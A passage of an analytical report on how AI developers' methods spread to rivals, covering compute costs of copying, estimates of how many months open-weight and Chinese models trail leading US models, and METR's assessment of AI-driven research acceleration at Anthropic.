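Epoch AI finds this explanation plausible but is wary of relying too heavily on one study. Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with fewer than 10¹⁷ operations and extrapolated about 100,000-fold to reach 2023 compute budgets. They acknowledge that few people have tried to make LSTMs scale well, so better settings might narrow the difference. Mertens and colleagues checked whether the slope β rose over their period, as it would if newer methods helped more at scale. The estimate rose from 0.64 to about 0.8, but the change was too uncertain to count as evidence either way.

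Large-scale methods may also be common because developers with growing budgets were looking for them, a possibility raised in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). If so, a developer with little compute might find more methods that suit a small budget. Data methods may already be an example. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little room for useless text, while large models can absorb messier data. A leaked data recipe would then help the follower more than the leader, although nobody has published a test of this at the largest scales.

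### What copying costs in compute

A follower that knows exactly what works could skip the leader's failed experiments, which are expensive. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three developers' spending on research compute with their spending on the final training runs of their released models.

| Developer | Research compute spending, about one year | Share for final training runs | Cost of final runs |
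|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai (2024–25) | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax (2024–25) | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax in total. If MiniMax had copied perfectly and put its whole budget into final runs, it would have spent about 29% as much on them as OpenAI did, reducing the gap from a factor of 35 to a factor of 3.4. That is roughly the most that copying could have narrowed the gap in a year, assuming OpenAI learned nothing from anyone else.

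MiniMax spent about three-quarters of its budget on work other than final training runs, such as experiments and generating data, and Z.ai spent nearly nine-tenths. Denain and Wu expected followers to put a larger share into final runs than the leader, since followers can learn what works from others. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, whose training cost Denain and Wu had to estimate, so three companies are too few to show whether the prediction holds.

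Followers have good reasons to keep experimenting, because a method can look good in small tests and fail in large ones. Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said this of many ideas. The Muon optimizer's advantage faded in larger training runs until Moonshot AI adjusted it. Gundlach and colleagues add that a method that helps only at large scale may look useless in a small test, so a developer with little compute may reject it. Josephson writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and check.

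Many useful methods take little compute to develop, though. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used in the main training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each had taken to develop. A developer with only the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, could have developed half of them. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required has doubled every year.

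After the experiments, the follower still needs a new training run, during which the leader's compute keeps growing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year. If its training compute grows at the same rate, it rises by about 40% during a three-month run. Training compute may be growing more slowly, because part of the $10 billion pays for serving customers.

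### What a smaller developer can still reach

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can still reach what the leader can do today, if it waits for better methods to cut the required compute tenfold. When methods improve by a factor g each year and everyone shares them, the wait in years is

ln(gap)/ln(g)

Epoch AI's best guess is that g is about 10, including gains from better data, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. An older estimate was about 3. The figures in the table are for a follower whose own compute doesn't grow.

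| Yearly gain in efficiency | Wait with a tenfold gap | Wait with a 3.3-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 40 months | 21 months |
| 3 times | 25 months | 13 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 6 months |
| 50 times | 7 months | 4 months |

Under these assumptions, a threefold gain from distillation roughly halves the wait. If methods give larger gains at larger scale, a small developer's efficiency improves more slowly than the usual rate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that efficiency doubled about every 13 months for a developer that stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, compared with eight months in the usual estimate. That would move such a developer from about the second row to the first. Secrecy also slows such a developer, because only methods that spread count towards g.

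Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argued in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that small developers will almost close the gap with larger ones. Each extra unit of compute improves a model's predictions less than the one before, so even a company whose compute grows exponentially faster than its rivals' would eventually have little advantage.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, whose group includes the same three researchers, found that this depends on what one measures. If a measure has a maximum, as a test score does, the follower's result eventually comes as close to the leader's as one likes. Without a maximum, the leader can stay ahead forever. (The gap still closes if the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.)

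A follower's model can nearly match the leader's on short tasks and still do far worse on long ones. Suppose the leader's model makes a mistake on 0.1% of the steps in a task and the follower's on 1%, and any mistake ruins the task. They succeed on 99.5% and 95% of five-step tasks, a difference most customers would hardly notice, but on 61% and 0.7% of 500-step tasks. The leader's model can handle tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate, and it keeps that advantage for as long as its error rate is ten times lower, even after both models score nearly 100% on short tasks.

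Fogelson and colleagues assume that all developers share better methods and hardware, but their long-run result still holds if developers keep some progress secret, as long as shared progress doesn't stop completely. It also holds if methods help more at larger scale. In either case, the result may take a long time to appear, and the gap between developers on a test with a maximum score usually widens before it narrows.

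Chess shows that extra compute can eventually stop mattering for some uses. A cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat people gains nothing from a far larger computer, even though it would beat the phone. But in markets where customers want only the best system, such as share trading, even a small lead could remain valuable.

Some capabilities, such as reliably helping a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, become dangerous at a fixed level, and the follower only has to reach that level. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that limiting a country's access to chips would delay such a capability but not prevent it, provided the country's hardware and methods keep improving.

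## How many months behind the leaders other developers are

Between October 2025 and December 2026, researchers mostly put the best open-weight and Chinese models three to eight months behind the leading American ones. They used different tests and counted months in different ways, so the same model can be 3.4 months behind by one measure and nearly seven by another.

### Turning scores into months

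A calendar lag is the time since a leader first reached the follower's score. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. The leader on 20 April was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro with 157.7, so the capability gap was 6.1 points.

Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap jumped to 7.8 points, while the lag grew by three days. But lags can jump too, because the leaders' best score rises in steps. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.94 in April 2026, just short of GPT-5's 150.00 from August 2025, so it was eight months behind. If it had scored 0.1 points higher, it would have passed GPT-5, and its lag would have been at least two months shorter.

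Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the leading closed models. The index it used has a margin of error of several points, so it treated close scores as ties. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model wasn't clearly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher at least 5% of the time. Without the allowance for ties, the average lag would have been six months.

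The average gap over the same period was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. The leaders gain about 14 points a year, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress (8/14 × 12 = 6.9). This is longer than the four-month figure mostly because that figure includes an allowance for ties, which takes off two months. The rest of the difference probably comes from uneven progress. For example, OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain about 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

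### Estimates from October 2025 to December 2026

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate covered almost three years. Epoch AI plotted the best closed score and the best open-weight score over time and averaged the horizontal distance between the two lines, which came to 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The lag varied widely over that period. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. Because the confidence interval is so wide, the rise to four months in May 2026 is weak evidence that the lag grew.

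CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, also in May. CAISI used nine tests in five fields and gave each field equal weight. It assumed that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))), and estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated ability was close to GPT-5's.

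*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers only cybersecurity. The institute reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. It also tested models on simulated company networks, where one attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier.

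In September, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated how far open models trail closed ones, using METR's data on the length of task that AI models can complete half the time. Its fitted curves put open models 4.4 months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On these curves, task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If these trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about a year, so the curves probably describe the recent past better than they predict the future. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. In July, Mozilla put the performance gap at "just 3%", which sounds much smaller than a lag of several months.

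Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two narrower estimates from the autumn, one for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly and one for cyber skills. In December, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gave nearly identical figures for Chinese models, and the two may well rely on the same data.

| Date | Source | Comparison | Lag |
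|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, many tests | 3.5 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, nine tests | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, many tests | 4 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
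| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | ChinaTalk | Chinese and American models | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | 80,000 Hours | Chinese and American models, dozens of tests | 6.5 months |

Some of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones and others compare Chinese models with American ones, but this difference matters little because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max, for example, scored slightly below the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released the same day.

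The table doesn't show a clear trend, because almost all the rows are based on different tests. UK AISI's figures are more useful for tracking change, since it had run similar tests on open-weight models from January to September 2025 and found lags of six to ten months. That suggests the cyber lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months doesn't show that the lag grew again, because Epoch AI used different tests.

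Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also found that followers are getting faster. They divided recent history into eras, chose tests to suit each one, and measured how long open models took to match the era's first leading model. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. In the current era of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era. Three eras are too few to establish that, and the fall from 8.5 months to six is less than a third, not a half.

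### Why the estimates disagree

Several groups tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) alone gives different lags for cyber skills and for all skills together.

| Source | Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
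| CAISI | Cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Four tests of AI agents | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | All tests | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI | Simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from developers tuning their models to public tests. Cloutier and colleagues point out that a developer can build training tasks that closely resemble a public test. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched models from about two months earlier, while CAISI found a lag of eight months. On six public tests of science, mathematics and programming in CAISI's set, V4 Pro averaged 88% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 87%. On the two tests whose questions are not public, V4 Pro averaged 45% and Opus 4.6 about 62%. DeepSeek may also have chosen to report the tests on which its model did well, whereas CAISI chose its tests before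 it saw any results.

Easy tests also make models look closer together. All four models in CAISI's comparison scored at least 90% on each of the three mathematics tests, so those tests gave little evidence of who was ahead.

The lag depends on the skill tested, even when the test is public. V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% of CAISI's public set of hacking challenges, and Opus 4.6 solved 46%. UK AISI found longer lags on network attacks than on short tasks, possibly because followers' models have more trouble with long plans. It considers the network results weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

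The choice of tests also changes the estimated lag in well-known cases of catching up. DeepSeek's R1 came out four months after OpenAI announced o1 and scored about as well on some reasoning tests. But on Cloutier and colleagues' wider set of tests, R1 was still 12 points behind o1-preview. DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated version in May 2025, which makes the lag 8.5 months.

A poor test set-up can make a follower look worse than it is. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai supplies. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and expects that it slightly underestimated them.

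Some estimates give the lag on the day a follower releases a model, and others average it over all days. Suppose a follower releases a model every six months, and each is four months behind the leader at release. The lag grows to ten months just before the next release, so it averages seven months. CAISI and yaroslavvb measure the lag at release, while Epoch AI's May estimate averages over all days. Epoch AI uses the best open-weight model from any developer, though, so frequent releases by several companies keep its average down.

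Release dates also hide how long a developer had a model before selling it. The lag between the dates when two models were finished is

lag between releases + leader's wait − follower's wait

Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, about 114 days before it released Fable 5. If a follower releases a matching model four months after such a release, and held that model back for one month, the leader had the capability nearly seven months before the follower did. Leaders' delays between training and release probably don't explain why followers seem to be catching up faster, because OpenAI waited even longer, 218 days, to release GPT-4.

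### Kimi K3 and the reported widening

In July 2026 Chinese developers briefly seemed to have caught up with American ones. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages, in tests by the evaluator Arena. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, put the lag at a couple of weeks, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

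A week after the release, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a much larger gap in hacking skills. On the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, the best models gained full control of the program in 20 on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Both findings can be right, because web design and hacking are different skills. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, but they still preferred Fable 5 for daily work.

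By November, news reports described a widening lag. Tom's Hardware projected that Chinese developers' lag could grow from 3–6 months to as many as nine if defences against distillation hold them back further. By CAISI's method, Chinese models were already about eight months behind in May.

The gaps on Artificial Analysis' general index in July and November aren't comparable, because Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between. Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 60 to 57 in July, and Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 65 to 47 in November, but Kimi K3's own score had dropped from 57 to 44 by mid-September.

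The delays at Chinese companies are better evidence of a slowdown. Z.ai did not release GLM-5.5 in November as planned, partly because of safeguards against distillation, according to a person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. An American rule that took effect on 19 November limits Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The rule came too late to explain much of Z.ai's delay, but it could push the release into 2027. Moonshot, which relies on rented overseas computing, expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses access to that computing completely. In the earlier example, doubling the interval raises the average lag from seven months to ten, even if each new model is still only four months behind on release.

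Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture. If that is true, defences against distillation should slow Moonshot down less than they slow Z.ai.

### The leading developers compared with each other

Leading closed developers are much closer to each other. Applying yaroslavvb's rule to Epoch AI's scores from May 2026 gives these lags.

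| Model | Release | Score | Earlier closed model with at least that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 149.9 | GPT-5 | 3.6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 155.3 | None | 0 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | April 2026 | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | April 2026 | 156.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8 months |
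| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | At least 5 months |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | April 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5 | 8 months |

The two-month lags in the table are within the index's margin of error. Between November 2025 and March 2026, the top score also passed from OpenAI to Google and back twice. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a model every 51 days on average in the current era, compared with every 120 days in the previous era. A new method may give one of these companies the best model for only a few weeks, but losing the lead doesn't mean its rivals have learned the method.

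A developer can close much of the gap quickly, as Meta did. Its Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, was nearly seven months behind the leaders on an earlier version of the same index. A year later, its Muse Spark was two months behind. Meta had a lot of compute and had hired researchers from its rivals at great expense. Both could have helped, and outsiders can't separate their effects.

### What a lag can show about copying

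A steady lag doesn't show that followers are copying the leader. Followers who copied each advance six months later would have a steady lag, but so would followers who made the same discoveries on their own with less compute, as long as their compute grew at the same rate as the leader's.

Suppose every developer's compute grows fourfold a year and its methods improve tenfold, so its effective compute grows 40-fold. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute, roughly the ratio of China's total to America's according to 80,000 Hours, would then be

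12 × ln(16)/ln(40) ≈ 9 months

behind, without learning anything more from the leader than the leader learned from it. The actual lag of about 6.5 months corresponds to a sevenfold gap in effective compute. Chinese developers would therefore be getting about twice as much out of each unit of compute as American ones. If methods improve only threefold a year, the same lag implies about four times as much. Distillation could account for an advantage of this size, but so could better engineering, and national totals are only a rough guide to what any one developer can use.

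ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't closely follow American developers, about twice the actual lag. If so, following them saves China about seven months. But this figure depends on estimates of how much time each route of copying saves, which can't be confirmed by measuring the lag.

The differences between skills are more informative. A follower that had learned a leader's general training methods would probably be behind by a similar amount on most skills. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was close to the leaders at web design but far behind at exploiting software flaws. It seems more likely that Moonshot copied particular skills or trained for them, although it may have cared less about hacking.

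Lags also don't measure differences in cost. At list prices, one of UK AISI's long network attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which suggests that DeepSeek has found much cheaper ways to run a model. This comparison overstates DeepSeek's advantage, though, because American developers also sell newer, smaller models. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, which has similar abilities, and found that V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more, depending on the test. List prices also include any profit the seller adds, so they measure running costs imperfectly.

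A lag in capability doesn't measure how long any particular method took to spread. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, but DeepSeek took at least ten months to release a model trained with Moonshot's version of the Muon optimizer.

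## Whether the gains from automated research stay inside the developer

Faster research into new methods through AI is itself a process gain, and Anthropic's is the best measured so far. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees between 12 August and 29 October. Anthropic showed them test scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

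Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. It rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

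METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. Its rough guess was that AI accounted for 80% of the speed-up by October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If Anthropic's pace had doubled, for example, it would have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

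The 1.9 estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because the interval covers only errors in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumption about how difficulty varies across the test tasks, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the estimate dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later change look bigger.

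AI's share of the speed-up is even less certain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. If that researcher is right, part of the gain may have come with people hired from other employers.

### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample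 size and framing, among other problems.

People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their own work. Thomas Kwa of METR points to an experiment from early 2025 in which open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with the tools explains some of that error and wouldn't apply at Anthropic. Still, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that AI helps as much there as having every employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking.

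Kwa tried to work out the real gain from code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, and their code output rises by a factor M, a standard economic model puts the rise in their total output at

U = M^β

With β = 0.5 and M = 8, U is about 2.8. However, AI may write more lines to do the same job, and researchers now write some code that was not worth writing by hand. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but others at METR disagree with the analysis.

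Researchers also need compute for their experiments. Kwa borrows a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed is proportional to U^0.55 × C^0.45, where C is compute. If compute stays the same, a U of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast.

| Measure at Anthropic | Period | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Staff polls about their own work | October 2026 | 12 times |
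| Code merged per contributor | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times |
| Staff survey, median answer | March 2026 | 4 times |
| Kwa's estimate of researchers' output | Second quarter of 2026 | About 2.5 times |
| METR's estimate of model progress | October 2026 | About 2 times |

The dates differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But a rival that heard only the Slack figure would greatly overestimate what it could gain by copying Anthropic.

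### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, forecasts and key intermediate measures. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

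Anthropic apparently believes that rivals could use what it knows, since it would otherwise have little reason to hide estimates of algorithmic progress from them. This is weak evidence that they could. Anthropic lost little by redacting the estimates, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, which is a reason to be careful with any internal forecast. METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it.

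Developers also misjudge what their rivals know. OpenAI reportedly assumed, wrongly, that other companies already knew about training on chains of thought. Anthropic could be making the opposite mistake by guarding findings that OpenAI and Google made months ago. The redactions don't show how long copying would take, either. A roadmap could spare a rival many failed experiments but still leave it with a year of engineering.

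Some useful information still got out. Readers of METR's report now know that a developer can roughly double its pace without speeding up the growth of its training compute, and that METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about that. Competitors who doubted that automated research was worth the money have less reason to now.

A company can keep even the size of a process gain private for a few months. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up below a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just under two, with a higher figure plausible, and Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that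 was occurring".

### The AI researcher, held back and then sold

Anthropic's speed-up depends on the AI system that does the research, the discoveries it helps make, the way staff work with it, and the compute that runs it. These spread in different ways.

The AI system is the easiest to pass on, since a developer can sell it. Like the welding robot, it is then a product innovation for its maker and a process innovation for its buyer. A rival that pays $200 a month for a model that saves it $2,000 of engineering time gets a rent spillover but learns nothing about how the model works.

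Developers don't sell their best models immediately. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026. Model 2 had finished training about three months or more before METR published. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. thezvi suggests that Anthropic may have kept Model 2 because it was specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up other developers.

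Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, eleven of them current or former employees of leading AI companies. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Of the 20 people with a clear view on whether companies would release models that can do AI research, ten expected such models to stay internal, four expected a public release, and six gave a mixed answer, such as that it would depend on the company.

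| Reason | Points towards | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the model would speed up competitors | Internal use | 12 |
| Compute is scarce and worth more in research | Internal use | 10 |
| Others could distill, copy or misuse the model | Internal use | 6 |
| Companies need revenue and investors | Public release | 10 |
| Governments would step in | Public release | 7 |

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed to take part may have been unusually interested in the subject. They also used Claude to sort the answers into categories. The reasons people gave are more informative than the counts. One researcher estimated that $100,000 of compute might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. If customers would pay $200,000 for the same compute, selling it would leave the company $800,000 worse off. A start-up founder answered that laboratories have to raise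 another $20 billion or so every year, and that holding a model back makes it harder to show growing revenue.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. In June it put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale, probably nearly four months after Mythos finished training.

Holding back a new model gains a developer less if rivals already have good models. Suppose a developer's newest internal model makes its research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the best model on sale makes a rival's research 1.6 times as fast. Holding the new model back for four months gains the developer 4 × (2 − 1.6), or 1.6 months of progress at the pace without AI. Against a rival with no AI help, it would gain four months. The gain from secrecy depends on how much more the new model speeds up research than the best one on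 sale, and that difference can be small.

One interviewee expected companies to keep a large model to themselves and sell cheaper models distilled from it. That would also make it harder for rivals to distill the best model.

Contracts offer the developer little protection once its model is on sale. The terms against building competing models, if read broadly, would cover training code that Claude writes for another AI developer. But a request to fix a slow data pipeline looks much the same whether it comes from a bank or a rival laboratory, and a seller that blocked all such requests would lose many of its best customers.

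### Discoveries made with AI

Suppose Anthropic's researchers, with a lot of help from Claude, find an optimizer better than Muon. Claude's help would not make the optimizer harder to copy. It would still be a few lines of mathematics that a departing employee could remember or a rival could find by experiment, and the company could decide to publish it.

Automated research could reduce the number of people who know a developer's methods. METR heard that AI speeds up Anthropic's work mainly by assisting researchers, and that it can't yet make the most important contributions to model training alone. There is still a person behind each major method who can change jobs. If AI systems start making important discoveries on their own, a company could do more research with fewer staff, and fewer people would take the results with them when they leave. METR reports some early signs of more autonomous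 work, so this could start to matter fairly soon.

A developer's methods could also leak through its models. Anthropic might train Claude on internal code and records of past experiments to make it more useful to its own staff, and a customer might then extract some of that material by asking the right questions. This would be a good reason to keep a specialised model like Model 2 inside the company, though there is no public evidence that it was Anthropic's reason.

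Rivals may also make the same discoveries sooner. If several developers ask similar models what to try next, and each can run many more experiments than before, they will probably find some of the same methods. A secret method is worth less when competitors are likely to find it themselves within weeks.

Knowledge could also leak through outside evaluators. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Confidentiality rules presumably bind the team, but a rival would have at least as much reason as Anthropic to try to hire someone who had just spent weeks with Anthropic's training data.

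### Working with the AI

According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Any competitor can understand this practice, but adopting it takes software that can launch and track hundreds of experiments, people who can tell which results to trust, and managers who will pay for the chips. Similarly, General Motors knew about Toyota's cords for stopping the assembly line long before its own workers used them.

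Comparing staff surveys gives a hint of how much the workflow matters. Kwa mentions a METR survey in which engineers and researchers from a range of workplaces said that AI made them about twice as productive. When Anthropic surveyed its staff in March 2026, the median answer was four times. Better working methods could explain the difference, but so could Anthropic's early access to Mythos or its staff's greater enthusiasm for their own product.

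The timing of the gains suggests that the model matters more than the company's experience in using it. Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Kwa links the 2.5 to the Opus 4.5 and 4.6 models and the jump to 5.8 to Mythos Preview. A company slowly learning to use a fixed tool would probably improve more smoothly. If most of the gain comes with each new model, much of it reaches other companies when they can buy that model or build one as good.

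Some of the gains would stay inside the developer. A rival that buys Claude in June has to adapt its tools and habits before it gets the full benefit, and by then Anthropic's staff may be using the next model. Anthropic's staff also have a say in how that model works, which a customer doesn't.

### The compute to run it

A rival that had the same model, methods and habits would still need chips. In Greenblatt's formula, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally productive researchers would do research at 0.1^0.45, or about 35%, of the leader's speed. To match the leader, it would need about 6.6 times as much research labour.

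A poorer developer can still employ many good engineers, as DeepSeek does. Getting enough research labour becomes harder when AI does the work, because the labour then also runs on chips. In the extreme case where AI does all the research and labour is proportional to compute, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute also has a tenth of its labour, and the follower's speed drops from 35% of the leader's to 10%.

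| Who does the research | Speed of a follower with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|
| People, equally many and equally good at both firms | 35% of the leader's |
| AI systems, in proportion to each firm's compute | 10% of the leader's |

The exponents are rough, and a leader's ten-thousandth AI researcher is surely less useful than its hundredth, so the real drop would be smaller, but the direction seems right. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi), the forecaster Peter Wildeford guesses that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as outside users do. This loose guess is about ordinary users, not rival laboratories, but it explains why two firms with the same model can get very different amounts of research out of it.

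METR's finding about training compute doesn't contradict this. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute that Anthropic uses to train its models, but that finding doesn't cover Anthropic's spending on experiments and AI agents. A company could speed up considerably by spending more on those. METR saw the figures for spending on agents, but too little of the evidence is public to tell how large a part it played.

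### When AI does the copying

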